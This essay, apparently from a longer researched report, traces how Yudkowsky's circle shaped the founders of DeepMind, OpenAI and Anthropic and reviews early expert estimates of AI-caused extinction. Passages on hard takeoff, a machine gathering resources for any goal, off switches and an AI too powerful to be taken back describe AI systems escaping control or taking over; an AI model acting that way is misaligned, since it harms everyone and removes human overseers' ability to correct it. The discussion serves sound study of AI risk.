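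Three months later, on 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and that the answer was almost definitely no. In that case, he thought, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", owned by a nonprofit. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation. Their messages are in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection posted on LessWrong.

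Legg had used much the same reasoning before he helped found DeepMind, and Altman now used it against Google, DeepMind's owner. Altman didn't explain in the email why Google would be less careful than his own group.

By 24 June Altman had a detailed plan for seven to ten researchers to start work in a spare building, with safety as "a first-class requirement". Five people would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world: Altman, Musk, Gates, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose Facebook fortune paid for Open Philanthropy's grants. Altman had also been planning a public letter in favour of regulation, but now suggested waiting until the laboratory was running to release it. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

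In 2026, Musk's lawyer told a jury that "the government was not stepping up", so Musk felt he had to act, according to *Elon Musk Testifies That He Started OpenAI to Prevent a ‘Terminator Outcome’*, a report from the trial. Musk may well have pressed the government in other ways, but in June 2015 he agreed to a plan in which the request for regulation would come after the laboratory.

Concern about extinction was also part of the preparations that autumn. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* describes an October email in which Altman proposed a safety board that would act as a "second key" before the laboratory released anything dangerous. He and Musk would be its first members. In November Altman added that the bylaws would require the directors' consent to release any technology that might put humanity at risk. Musk explained that he would give the project time that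 SpaceX and Tesla needed because, if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term existential threat, "action should follow belief".

Musk also suggested a name, "Freemind", to contrast with what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". He told Brockman to announce $1 billion in funding because $100 million would sound hopeless next to Google. He promised to cover whatever others didn't give, and eventually gave about $38 million.

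OpenAI announced itself on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit to develop AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". In a joint interview with the journalist Steven Levy, quoted in Elektor's *OpenAI*, Altman said that AI should be freely available to everyone rather than "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human".

### The rationalists object

OpenAI's founders feared that a machine would get out of control and kill everyone, which is the subject of Altman's February post. They also feared that a machine would stay under control and its owner would use it to rule the world. Giving AI to everybody helps with the second danger but not the first, which it may make worse.

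Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and a popular writer among the rationalists, made this objection six days after the launch. His Slate Star Codex essay *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) contains a parable about a world where people fear that one country will monopolise atomic weapons. To prevent this, they send every household instructions for a cheap bomb that blows up half the planet if anybody builds it slightly wrong. This prevents a monopoly, but both hemispheres are destroyed within a week.

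On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the released emails sent Musk a link to this essay and warned that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger. Musk forwarded it to his co-founders. Sutskever replied within the hour that the essay was about a hard takeoff. He accepted its argument that if takeoff is hard and a safe AI is more difficult to build than an unsafe one, sharing everything helps an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build an unsafe one. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AI. The "Open" in its name, he wrote, meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and it was "totally OK to not share the science", though sharing was still useful in the meantime for recruiting. Musk answered, "Yup".

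This exchange is the clearest sign in the early emails of the rationalists' influence. Less than a month after OpenAI's launch, a critic used a rationalist's essay against the company, and its chief scientist discussed the objection in the community's vocabulary without having to explain it. The exchange also shows that the founders argued for openness more strongly in public than in private.

They didn't settle which future they expected. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for a magazine, saying that if there were many AIs of about the same ability, "they could keep any one bad actor in check". This is close to the world Hanson predicted. Sutskever, in his reply to Alexander, took seriously the possibility that one machine would leap ahead. In that case the others couldn't keep it in check, and distributing AI widely would offer no protection.

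Musk mostly worried about DeepMind. In February 2016 he wrote that its chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. Three days later he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that a victory for its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" would be really bad news. That April, a reporter asked him about Mark Zuckerberg calling his fears hysterical. Musk replied that he and his co-founders had created OpenAI because AI's power should be widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person.

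The same fear soon divided the founders. In September 2017, when they were discussing a for-profit company to raise more money, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They agreed that Hassabis might create one, but said Musk's terms would let him become a dictator too. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked him whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. According to notes by one of Musk's aides, Altman said Karnofsky was "irked" by the for-profit plan and might give more if OpenAI remained a nonprofit. Musk left the board in February 2018.

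### What they said later

On 3 February 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Smoking Robot (2023), a newsletter, quotes the whole message. Altman gave three reasons: Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anybody took AGI seriously, and "was critical in the decision to start openai".

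Altman's claim about DeepMind is well supported, since Yudkowsky introduced its founders to Thiel. The claim about OpenAI is harder to check because Altman didn't say how Yudkowsky influenced its founding. Yudkowsky's ideas had reached Altman through Bostrom's book and through people such as Muehlhauser and probably Brockman. Yudkowsky had also helped to create DeepMind, the rival that Altman and Musk wanted to beat. Either influence would make the claim roughly true, even if Yudkowsky never advised anyone to start a laboratory.

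Altman also had a motive to exaggerate. Yudkowsky had been accusing companies like his of bringing about the end of humanity, and the newsletter took the tweet as retaliation. The tweet was not neutral praise, since it told Yudkowsky that he had done more than anyone to cause what he most fears. Still, Altman gave him more credit than politeness required, and the tweet fits what Altman wrote in 2015.

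Musk attributes OpenAI's founding to an insult from Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. Musk sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024, claiming that they had betrayed its mission as a charity, and testified on 28 April 2026. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes him as telling the jury, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'", meaning someone who unfairly prefers humans to digital forms of life. Page had predicted that AI would bring utopia. *Musk takes the stand in AI war against Altman* (Courthouse News) describes Musk's testimony as monotone until he came to this story.

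Musk dated the conversation to 2015. Metz and colleagues place an argument between the two men at Musk's birthday party that July, while Isaacson has them quarrelling at a party in 2013. If it happened in July 2015, Altman had already proposed the laboratory and Musk had agreed to the plan. Musk had also been warning about AI in public since June 2014. The quarrel may have convinced him that Google couldn't be trusted with AI, but it can't be the whole reason that OpenAI exists.

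Altman's testimony on 12 May is closer to the emails. He told the jury that OpenAI was started partly because "we didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person" (Fortune, 2026). He used this argument against Musk. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports his account that the co-founders asked Musk in 2017 what would happen to his control of the company when he died. Altman recalled Musk saying that maybe it should pass to his children.

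The trial didn't settle whose version was right. Fortune (2026) reported that on 18 May the jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, so jurors didn't have to decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its purpose.

The documents support parts of both men's stories. They show that the founders feared Google and DeepMind, wanted to spread control over AI, and discussed threats to humanity's existence before they had a company to defend. They offer much less support for Altman's claim about Yudkowsky. Field's list of more than 40 exhibits from the first week mentions neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom. That isn't strong evidence against the claim, because lawyers chose the exhibits for a dispute over money and promises, in which nobody needed to prove what Altman had read. OpenAI also had its own reason for publishing emails in 2024, which was to argue that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit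 company.

In July 2026, Musk told the editor of The Economist that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's near-total hold on AI. The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026) reports that he now thinks founding OpenAI, and the later departure of the people who started Anthropic, sped up the race he had hoped to slow down. By July 2026, he also had his own AI company, xAI, in that race.

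## Would founders have come to the same views without Yudkowsky's circle?

All the founders described so far came across Yudkowsky's ideas, whether in person, in his essays or through Bostrom's book. That alone doesn't show that the ideas changed what any of them did. Someone who already feared intelligent machines might have looked for the essays for that reason, and people might have picked up the same fear from a film without ever reading them.

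### Testing the claim

Three questions help to separate influence from mere contact.

1. Did the founder's concern come after the contact? If it came before, the contact can't have caused it.
2. Did he have another source for the same concern? If so, he might have reached it anyway.
3. Does the evidence date from the time or from later memory? Memory is less reliable, and the head of a company also has a reputation to protect.

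Founders could have found warnings about AI in plenty of other sources. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that more capable machines brought the catastrophe of machine rule nearer. Wiener also wrote there that a machine pursues the purpose people give it, which may not be the one they meant. In 1993 Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and counted human extinction among the possible results. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* magazine in April 2000 that robots, engineered organisms and tiny self-copying machines could endanger the human species. When Yudkowsky founded his Institute that July, he was still in a hurry to build a superintelligence.

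Even Ray Kurzweil, the best-known optimist, mentioned the danger. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which Shane Legg read as a young engineer, Kurzweil gave a planet at Earth's stage of development only "a better than even chance of making it through". Émile Torres, a philosopher who once worked for Kurzweil and now campaigns against this way of thinking, quotes the line in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (2026).

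| Founder | Did the concern follow contact? | Other source at hand | Date of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | Yes, by his own account, after Yudkowsky's talk in 2000 | Kurzweil's book | Mostly later memory |
| Jaan Tallinn | Yes, after a year of reading | None that he mentions | From the time: his first email to Yudkowsky |
| Elon Musk | Unclear, because accounts of his lunch with Hassabis conflict | Science fiction, such as the *Terminator* films | Later memory for the lunch; from the time for Bostrom's book |
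| Sam Altman | Yes: his February 2014 post has no warning of extinction, and his February 2015 post does | Progress in deep learning, his own studies | From the time for Bostrom's book; later memory for Yudkowsky |
| Dario Amodei | Yes, but years later: he doubted the argument in 2011 and 2013 | Kurzweil, progress in deep learning | From the time for his doubts; later memory for his change of mind |

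Tallinn is the clearest case of influence, although he might also have come across Vinge or Joy. Legg's case is less clear because he credits both the talk and Kurzweil's book, and nobody can now separate their effects.

Yudkowsky influenced Altman indirectly, largely through Bostrom's book. Altman might have become worried about AI without the book, because Google had just bought DeepMind and people in his position were starting to ask what the technology could do.

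A New York Times profile from November 2026, which Torres quotes at length, describes a night in 2007 when Amodei, then at Princeton, discussed Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* with a visiting friend and said that machines might surpass the human brain within their lifetimes. This was four years before his recorded call with Tallinn, so he may well have encountered Kurzweil's ideas first. According to Torres, the profile describes both Kurzweil and Yudkowsky as major influences on Amodei's outlook and reports that he had long worried the Singularity could go wrong. That worry is hard to reconcile with his doubts on the call, unless he already feared such machines but didn't think Yudkowsky's theory described them.

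Several of these men would therefore probably have come across the idea of a dangerous superintelligence anyway, but they would have been less likely to find a detailed argument for it, or a group of people who spent their evenings looking for flaws in that argument.

### Why Yudkowsky and not Kurzweil?

In the 2000s Kurzweil was far more famous than Yudkowsky and predicted much the same event, but no movement of engineers formed around him. Zack Davis, a member of the rationalist community since its beginnings, raised this in a letter of 20 August 2025 to Cade Metz, a New York Times reporter then writing a book about the community. Metz had often compared belief in the Singularity to religion. Davis replied that the comparison fits Kurzweil, with his talk of immortality, much better than Yudkowsky. If people had mainly wanted a faith, we would expect them to have followed Kurzweil.

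Davis thinks Yudkowsky won followers because his essays on reasoning were "recognizably credible to Silicon Valley types" who already spoke the language of science and technology. One example Davis gives is Yudkowsky's parable about a journalist who has to explain why bond prices moved. After the fact, the journalist can make up a reason for a rise as easily as for a fall. Beforehand, he has limited time to prepare excuses, so how he divides it between the two shows how strongly he expects each. Similarly, someone who says there is a 70% chance of sun should be right about seven times in ten.

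The parable may have worked partly because it has nothing to do with AI. A programmer could test this kind of lesson against daily life, find it sound, and then listen to the same author on superintelligence. Davis believes Yudkowsky had to "back up" and write the essays because most people first thought the subject sounded like religion. Davis reacted the same way in his diary when he was 17.

This explanation fits Tallinn, who searched the argument for bugs as he would a program, and Greg Brockman, who held a LessWrong reading group at Stripe, but there is no sign that it fits Musk. Davis is an insider who wanted the book to take his community's ideas seriously, and he compares only two people, who differed in many ways. Kurzweil told readers that the Singularity was coming and would probably go well, which left them little to do, while Yudkowsky said it would go badly unless somebody worked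 to prevent that, and his institute needed money and researchers.

Kurzweil also had some effect, since at least two of the five founders in the table, Legg and Amodei, read him. But his readers didn't usually fund, hire and argue with one another as Yudkowsky's did.

Michael Vassar, who once ran the Singularity Institute, gave Metz a less flattering explanation in October 2025. He said that Kurzweil's predictions had sounded ridiculous and then come true, while Yudkowsky's reputation had grown much faster without a similar record. He guessed that alarming forecasts are better rewarded than correct ones. That could explain why Yudkowsky became famous after ChatGPT, but not why Legg and Tallinn took the subject seriously when warnings about AI attracted hardly any attention.

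### Money, faith and community

Money and friendship explain much of the link between founders and Yudkowsky's circle, even if the circle persuaded no one. The LessWrong post *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* lists some of Peter Thiel's ties to the community: he funded MIRI early, spoke at the first Effective Altruism Summit in 2013, supported a group called Leverage Research for many years, and gave fellowships to several people around LessWrong. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, adds that Thiel's complaints about slow technological progress pushed Altman towards "hard tech", including AI, when Altman ran Y Combinator. Someone worried about slow progress could build AI without ever fearing it.

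This explanation is based on gifts, guest lists and introductions, which are easier to check than beliefs. It accounts well for how DeepMind got its first money, but it can't explain why people came to believe the argument. Thiel gave money for years without sharing the fear, and Tallinn first gave money only after the essays had persuaded him.

Other critics think the ideas spread because they met a need that religion used to meet. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker argues that Vinge, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky drew on science fiction to create an "ideology of technological salvation", in which people only have to get AI right for it to solve everything else, including death. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025), a favourable review of the book, compares AI's prophets to Renaissance alchemists. Torres and the computer scientist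 Timnit Gebru group seven overlapping movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority). They see these as a single ideology that promises utopia through AI. *Why Silicon Valley’s Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You* (Bucar, 2026) argues that technology leaders' eschatology, their beliefs about how the world ends, is shaping what they build.

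This explanation is right about the shared lineage, since Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson all wrote to the same Extropian mailing list. Some reported behaviour also fits it. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a profile in The Information, quotes an Anthropic investor who finds Amodei more like a religious leader than a chief executive. The profile also describes long staff meetings twice a month at which Amodei talks about AI, politics, war and the human future. The investor's remark is some evidence of Amodei's manner, but very little evidence of where his beliefs came from.

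The larger difficulty is that a belief can resemble religion and still be true, or have reached someone through an ordinary argument. Davis insists that readers took AI risk as a literal description of the world, like the risk of an asteroid strike. Farrell doesn't claim that the resemblance settles the matter. He cites the sociologist Max Weber's theory that Calvinists' fear of damnation made them work and save, which helped to build capitalism. He suggests that hopes of eternal life may have done something similar for AI, but adds, "Perhaps not." He is less careful when he writes that "rationalists and longtermists" founded OpenAI. Brockman had read the rationalists, but nothing in the early emails shows that Musk or Altman belonged to either group.

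Torres's own life is some of the best evidence that a person could go from fearing the technology to taking part without any help from Yudkowsky, though it is only one case and comes from memory. Torres read *The Singularity Is Near* in about 2006 and was horrified by Kurzweil's odds. The book then convinced Torres that nobody could stop the technology, and ten years later Torres was working as a research assistant on Kurzweil's sequel.

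Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, treat AI safety as a community with its own ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. They trace the origins of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety, then describe four channels through which the ideas spread: careers advice and web forums, forecasts, research papers, and prize competitions. These channels help explain how thousands of people who never met Yudkowsky came to work on AI safety.

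The study by Ahmed and colleagues explains less about the founders, because most of these channels developed after Legg and Tallinn had formed their views. It also describes this community in depth rather than comparing it with others, such as the researchers who study the harms AI does now. Many young fields have forums and prizes, so without a comparison it is hard to say whether this one is unusually closed. The paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. Hendrix (2024) reports in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that the issue's editors think the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can publish.

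More recent work suggests that the founders' concerns still influence the field. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find that people in the field tend to describe its goal in terms of catastrophes from future systems, rather than using the simpler definition of AI safety as any research meant to reduce harm from AI. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that AI safety researchers escaped some of academia's bad habits by building their own institutions, but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

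### Did the warnings speed up AI?

If Yudkowsky's circle influenced the founders, it may also have helped cause the race it feared. Transformer's *Book Review* of Yudkowsky's 2025 book calls his warnings "not just alarming, but intoxicating". Writers who tell ambitious people that a machine could remake the world also tell them that it would be the most important thing anyone could build.

MIRI's leaders accept part of this charge. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, admit to "downstream effects that we now regard with ambivalence or regret". They give two examples. They introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel, and Altman has said that Yudkowsky was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. They aren't sure that Altman is right, and they add in a footnote that Yudkowsky had objected to OpenAI as "a terrible, terrible idea". On its website,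 MIRI says of its work as a whole that "our efforts failed to prevent the current emergency".

According to Big Think, Yudkowsky told the journalist Ezra Klein that the day OpenAI launched was the day he realised humanity probably wouldn't survive. He gave his reason in an undated remark on the quotation website Quotewise. He thought the founders were trying to keep AI from a secret elite, when the real problem was that nobody knew how to build it properly. Musk did say at the launch, in an interview that Slate Star Codex quotes, that having many AIs was probably better than having a few.

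How much time the circle's help saved depends on what would have happened without it. Tremendous' *Why almost every investor passed on DeepMind* (2026), a post by an investor, describes Hassabis pitching in 2010 to countless investors, almost all of whom turned him down. Without Thiel, DeepMind might have started later, with less money, or not at all. But Hassabis already wanted to build powerful AI, and the Toronto program that made investors keen on the subject in 2012 was developed independently of Yudkowsky. If DeepMind had started then, it would have lost about two years, and the field as a whole would probably have lost less.

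OpenAI's effect is harder to estimate. Transformer's article on insularity points out that training a language model once took only a handful of chips, so a university lab could in theory have made the breakthrough that led to GPT. OpenAI made it first, in 2018, though others could presumably have done so before long. OpenAI also gave Google a serious rival, and Musk himself now thinks this sped up the race.

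Some people in the community see all this as a success. They argue that powerful AI was coming anyway, and that without Yudkowsky it would have come from a bank's trading desk or a technology giant with no interest in the danger. Some evidence supports this view. DeepMind's founders turned down Facebook's higher offer over safety conditions. According to the profile that 凤凰网 translated, Amodei's safety team at OpenAI worried before training GPT-3 that the model might turn out to be AGI, and this concern delayed a $1 billion investment from Microsoft for months.

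But Google, one of the giants in question, bought DeepMind. Microsoft eventually invested in OpenAI, and Amodei and several colleagues then left to start a third competitor, Anthropic. The founders' caution delayed some decisions and changed some contracts, but their companies added to the race.

### How fear became a reason to build

Yudkowsky and Soares write that in the early years MIRI's warnings were "the ones you needed to dismiss" before working on really intelligent machines. Some people in the industry did dismiss them, but Legg debated them in public and Altman repeated them. Both accepted that the danger was real but rejected the advice to hold back.

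A founder who worries about superintelligence could sensibly join the race to build it if he thought that would lower the total risk. Suppose a careless company would cause a disaster with probability *r* if it got there first, and a careful one with a lower probability *c*. If the founder stays out, the risk is *r*. If he starts a careful company that he thinks has a chance *w* of beating the careless one, the risk is *wc* + (1 − *w*)*r*, plus some extra risk *h* because another competitor makes everyone hurry. Joining lowers the total risk only if *h* is less than *w*(*r* − *c*).

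In a made-up example, the risk is 30% if the careless company wins and 10% if the careful one does. A careful founder with a one in four chance of winning cuts the overall risk from 30% to 25% by joining the race, as long as nobody speeds up. If the extra competition adds more than five percentage points, he raises the risk overall. If he is no more careful than his rival, joining doesn't lower the risk and still adds to the pressure to rush.

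Founders are badly placed to judge either figure. Each tends to think he is the careful one, and each new company gives the next founder another rival to worry about. Musk and Altman worried about Hassabis. According to the profile in The Information, Amodei has long feared that Altman and OpenAI would end up controlling the most powerful AI, so much so that people at Anthropic joke about it.

Jacob Coxon, who spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning from Anthropic in September 2026, has described the same reasoning. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* quotes him as saying that Anthropic's people understand the stakes but believe "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". Fortune (2026) reported that he told his X followers that both companies cared more about beating their rivals than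 about safety.

Two months later, the day before Anthropic sold its first shares to the public, a large group of critics attacked this reasoning. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signers say that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". They conclude that it "is not a safe AI company" and reject what they call its attempt to gain power "in the name of the greater good". The nonprofit's press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), contrasts the company's safety branding with its conduct. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in the nonprofit's newsletter, *AISN #86*, that the statement gained more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

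The signers doubt that *c* is much lower than *r*. Their best evidence is that Anthropic has, in their words, "quietly weakened its safety pledges". In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous to develop safely. Anthropic defended the change with the founders' usual argument. FoxxeLabs' *AI Safety Alliance Fractures as Companies Abandon Safety Commitments Under Competitive Pressure* quotes the company as saying that a pause could make the world less safe if "less careful actors plowed ahead". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the same trend across the industry that July. A careful company that has to keep up with careless ones may come to behave like them, and then its taking part does little good.

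Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model by six weeks is evidence on the other side, although the delay is short. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company has made real sacrifices to take some bold stands and has a fairly strong safety culture, but not a strong enough one. He argues that a company can be the best available and still fall short of what the situation requires. On that view, Amodei and the signers could both be right, because Anthropic could be more careful than its rivals and still not be safe.

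The signers have very different reasons for distrusting Anthropic. Soares believes that any superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, campaigns for faster technological progress. George Hotz of comma.ai also signed, as did people who run their own AI companies. They agree that Anthropic shouldn't be trusted with so much power, but they would disagree about who should have it instead, or whether anyone should. They also don't say which company would be leading the field if Amodei had stayed out of it.

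## What chance of extinction did early figures give, and what exactly were they estimating?

In June 2011, less than a year after DeepMind's founders had started work, Shane Legg estimated the chance that people would die out soon after human-level AI arrived: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." Other estimates from those years ranged from zero to "double digits." The estimates differ so much partly because people disagreed about AI, and partly because they were estimating different things.

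### What Legg was answering

Legg was replying to an email from Alexander Kruel, who posted on LessWrong as XiXiDu and was interviewing experts about AI. Kruel asked for the probability of "negative" and "extremely negative" consequences of "badly done AI". He defined "negative" as human extinction and "extremely negative" as human suffering.

Legg answered that it depended a lot on definitions. He thought humans would probably go extinct eventually and that technology would likely play a part, but that this might take a million years. He put the chance of extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at 5% to 50%, and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. *AI Industry Leaders*, a collection of quotations compiled by the campaign group ControlAI, still includes the answer but leaves out that last remark.

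Legg's range of 5% to 50% is better read as an admission of ignorance than as a forecast. Nothing in it favours one value over another, so reducing it to a single figure adds something Legg didn't say. The midpoint is 27.5%, for example, but the geometric mean, which is as many times larger than 5% as it is smaller than 50%, is about 16%.

Legg's other answers help explain why he was so unsure. He suspected that the human team who understood the first human-level AI would make it much cleverer before it was likely to improve itself. Self-improvement might then go very fast, or it might be impossible because each gain in intelligence might need far more computing power than the last. He still thought, as he had told Yudkowsky in 2008, that safety work would be shaky until people knew how such a machine would work.

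He was more confident about how AI compared with other dangers. He called it his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered disease a close second. He thought prolonged suffering was unlikely, since a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would probably do so efficiently. He wanted much more money spent on the problem, but he worried that once everyone took it seriously, large companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

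One LessWrong reader said he was more afraid of Legg than of researchers who dismissed the danger. He wrote that Legg did excellent technical work and ranked AI as the greatest risk, yet still cheered when someone got a simplified version of AIXI to run.

### Kruel's other experts

Kruel wanted to learn how aware academics were of the danger and to make them more aware of it. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, counts 37 interviewees in its summary, *Kruel AI Interviews*, and says the series probably ended in 2012. Gyrodiot (2020), in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, says it ran until 2013. Most interviewees worked on AI, but Kruel also wrote to a few outsiders, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the historian Richard Carrier.

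The people who answered Kruel were not a representative sample. He said he was writing to many hundreds of researchers, and most evidently didn't take part. He wrote first to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who never replied. A roboticist declined because he was "not a futurist". Another expert felt too poorly informed to comment publicly, though he might say more "in private in a bar".

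Most of those who answered found extinction implausible, according to AI Impacts. Brandon Rohrer, a roboticist at Sandia National Laboratories, put it below 1% but called his numbers wild guesses. Tim Finin, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, said 0.1%. Peter Gacs said "near 1%", and Paul Cohen, who led a school of information science in Arizona, said near zero. Pat Hayes, a veteran AI researcher, answered, "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous."

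Jürgen Schmidhuber gave the most evasive reply. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* (XiXiDu, 2011), he put the chance of badly done AI wiping people out at "Low for the next few months." Even someone very worried about the following decade could have given that answer. He also thought there was a high chance that, over the next few decades, an AI would improve itself to far beyond human level within hours or days.

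Twenty of the experts gave full sets of dates for human-level AI. Their median estimates were a 10% chance by 2025, 50% by 2035 and 90% by 2070. So at least some of these researchers expected human-level AI within a few decades and didn't expect it to kill everyone.

Nils Nilsson, a Stanford professor who had been in the field almost from its beginning, put the chance of extinction at 0.01% during this century, and wrote, "Beyond that, who knows?" Yet he gave a 90% chance that machines would be able to do about 80% of human jobs by 2100, and a 90% chance that such a machine could make itself superhuman within five years. Multiplying these gives roughly an 80% chance of superhuman AI this century, so his 0.01% would mean that such an AI had only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of causing extinction.

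Commenters on *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2* found this combination odd, though one defended it. That commenter wrote that Nilsson was picturing machines that do jobs, and that a machine working for an office supplier would aim to fill orders for paperclips, not to make as many as possible. Despite his low figure, Nilsson called LessWrong's goals "extremely important" and wanted spending on safety to start small and grow as AGI came closer.

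### Why the numbers were so low

Several of the experts were rejecting an idea Yudkowsky didn't hold. Hayes saw no reason why a machine should feel anything about people, friendly or unfriendly. He compared a superintelligent machine to an unworldly "boffin" who wants only to be left alone to think. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, said a pot plant was more likely to take over the world than a self-aware AI. But the paperclip machine argument doesn't depend on the machine having feelings. One reader noticed that even Hayes's boffin could do more thinking if it had more resources.

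Kruel's readers complained that most of the experts had never encountered the strongest version of the argument, in which almost any goal gives a machine a reason to gather resources. Kruel doubted that knowing it would have made much difference, because he had read it himself and found it unconvincing, even though he took the danger more seriously than most of the people he interviewed. He thought the argument started by assuming that a machine would take every goal to its logical extreme.

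Other interviewees had objections that did apply to Yudkowsky's case:

- J. Storrs Hall, who had written a book about giving machines a conscience, thought research was held up mostly by the cost of experiments and of gathering data. More intelligence wouldn't remove that limit. In *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3* he called extinction "unlikely but not inconceivable", and expected that if it happened the AI would be part of some army's doomsday device.
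- Michael Littman, a specialist in machines that learn by trial and error, thought a mind couldn't make itself much more intelligent by introspection, because it has to test its ideas in the real world, which takes time. He put the chance of extinction at "epsilon", the mathematician's word for a number as close to zero as you like.
- William Uther, another AI researcher, thought an off switch would deal with most such problems. He also pointed out that a laboratory of 50 researchers is arguably cleverer than any one person, and laboratories haven't set off an explosion by designing ever better laboratories.
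- David Plaisted, a computer scientist in North Carolina, expected people to be so worried about intelligent computers that they would take precautions. His optimism relied on other people being less relaxed than he was.

Pei Wang, who was trying to build a general AI, refused to give a number. He said it made little sense to talk about "probability" in this case unless the word lost all its mathematical meaning. He accepted that AI could lead to extinction, but said the same of physics, chemistry and biology. He compared asking for a provably friendly AI to asking parents for a provably ethical baby.

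The low numbers are therefore some evidence that working researchers weren't worried in 2011 and 2012, but much weaker evidence that they had examined the argument and found it wrong. Littman had surveyed his colleagues about AI in 2001, and he thought such surveys reveal more about researchers' state of mind than about the future. He was somewhat irritated himself, because whenever he demonstrated a learning robot, he said, somebody asked whether it was the first step towards Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films.

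### A question that kept changing

Kruel also changed his question over time. He had asked Schmidhuber about people "being wiped out by badly done AI". He soon defined "badly done" as an AGI that can modify itself and "is not provably non-dangerous", which covers far more machines than the phrase suggests. After LessWrong readers criticised the wording, he dropped "badly done" and asked about any machine that met the definition. The last version, in LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI*, asks about extinction "within 100 years". Two people who both answered "1%" might therefore have been estimating the risk from different machines over different periods.

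Some of the criticism was harsh. One reader feared that Kruel's questions would mainly make researchers less willing to listen to serious arguments about AI. An earlier version in the edit history of XiXiDu's *Interview Series On Risks From AI* called the series "unreflective, poorly thought-out", but a later edit removed those words. The experts also read the comments, and one wrote to Kruel, "You asked, I answered, they think I'm an idiot."

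### Two very small numbers

Abram Demski, a doctoral student who admired Yudkowsky's writing, was one of the few interviewees to show his working. Kruel approached him in about 2012 because a LessWrong reader had said he was afraid of him: Demski wrote brilliant comments there and had still taken a paid job helping to design a self-improving AI. He described one route to extinction and gave a rough probability for each thing it required:

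| The AI … | Probability |
|---|---|
| has long-term goals of its own | 0.1 |
| has not learned from people how to behave | 0.1 |
| gets hold of spare computing power on the internet | 0.9 |
| has a goal that implies human extinction | 0.5 |
| has no equally capable rivals | 0.1 |

Multiplied together, these give 0.00045. Demski rounded this up to 0.001, or one in a thousand, to allow for other routes. His first version mistakenly included an extra factor of 0.1, which made his final figure ten times smaller until a reader spotted the error.

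The result is very sensitive to the guesses. If each 0.1 had been 0.3, a small change given how uncertain the guesses were, the product would have been about 1.2%, or 27 times as large. Demski himself noticed that the risk kept shrinking as he listed things that might lower it and multiplied them, and he wondered whether he had found so many because he was looking for them.

The smallest nonzero estimate came from Richard Carrier, who supported the Singularity Institute's work. He put the chance of an AI wiping people out against their will at less than 10^(−20). That much confidence seems hard to justify about a machine that doesn't exist. Someone who made one claim with the same confidence every second since the Big Bang would probably never have been wrong.

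Carrier reached his estimate by dividing bad AIs into two kinds. The first has more power than its makers intended and causes trouble, perhaps even deaths, before people get it under control. He thought something like this was probably inevitable, but put the chance of it causing extinction below 10^(−20). One reader observed that this was hardly a prediction, because Carrier had described this kind as one that people defeat. The second kind has so much power that people can't take it away. Carrier put the chance of extinction at 33% to 67% if one were built, and the chance of anyone building one at less than 10^(−20).

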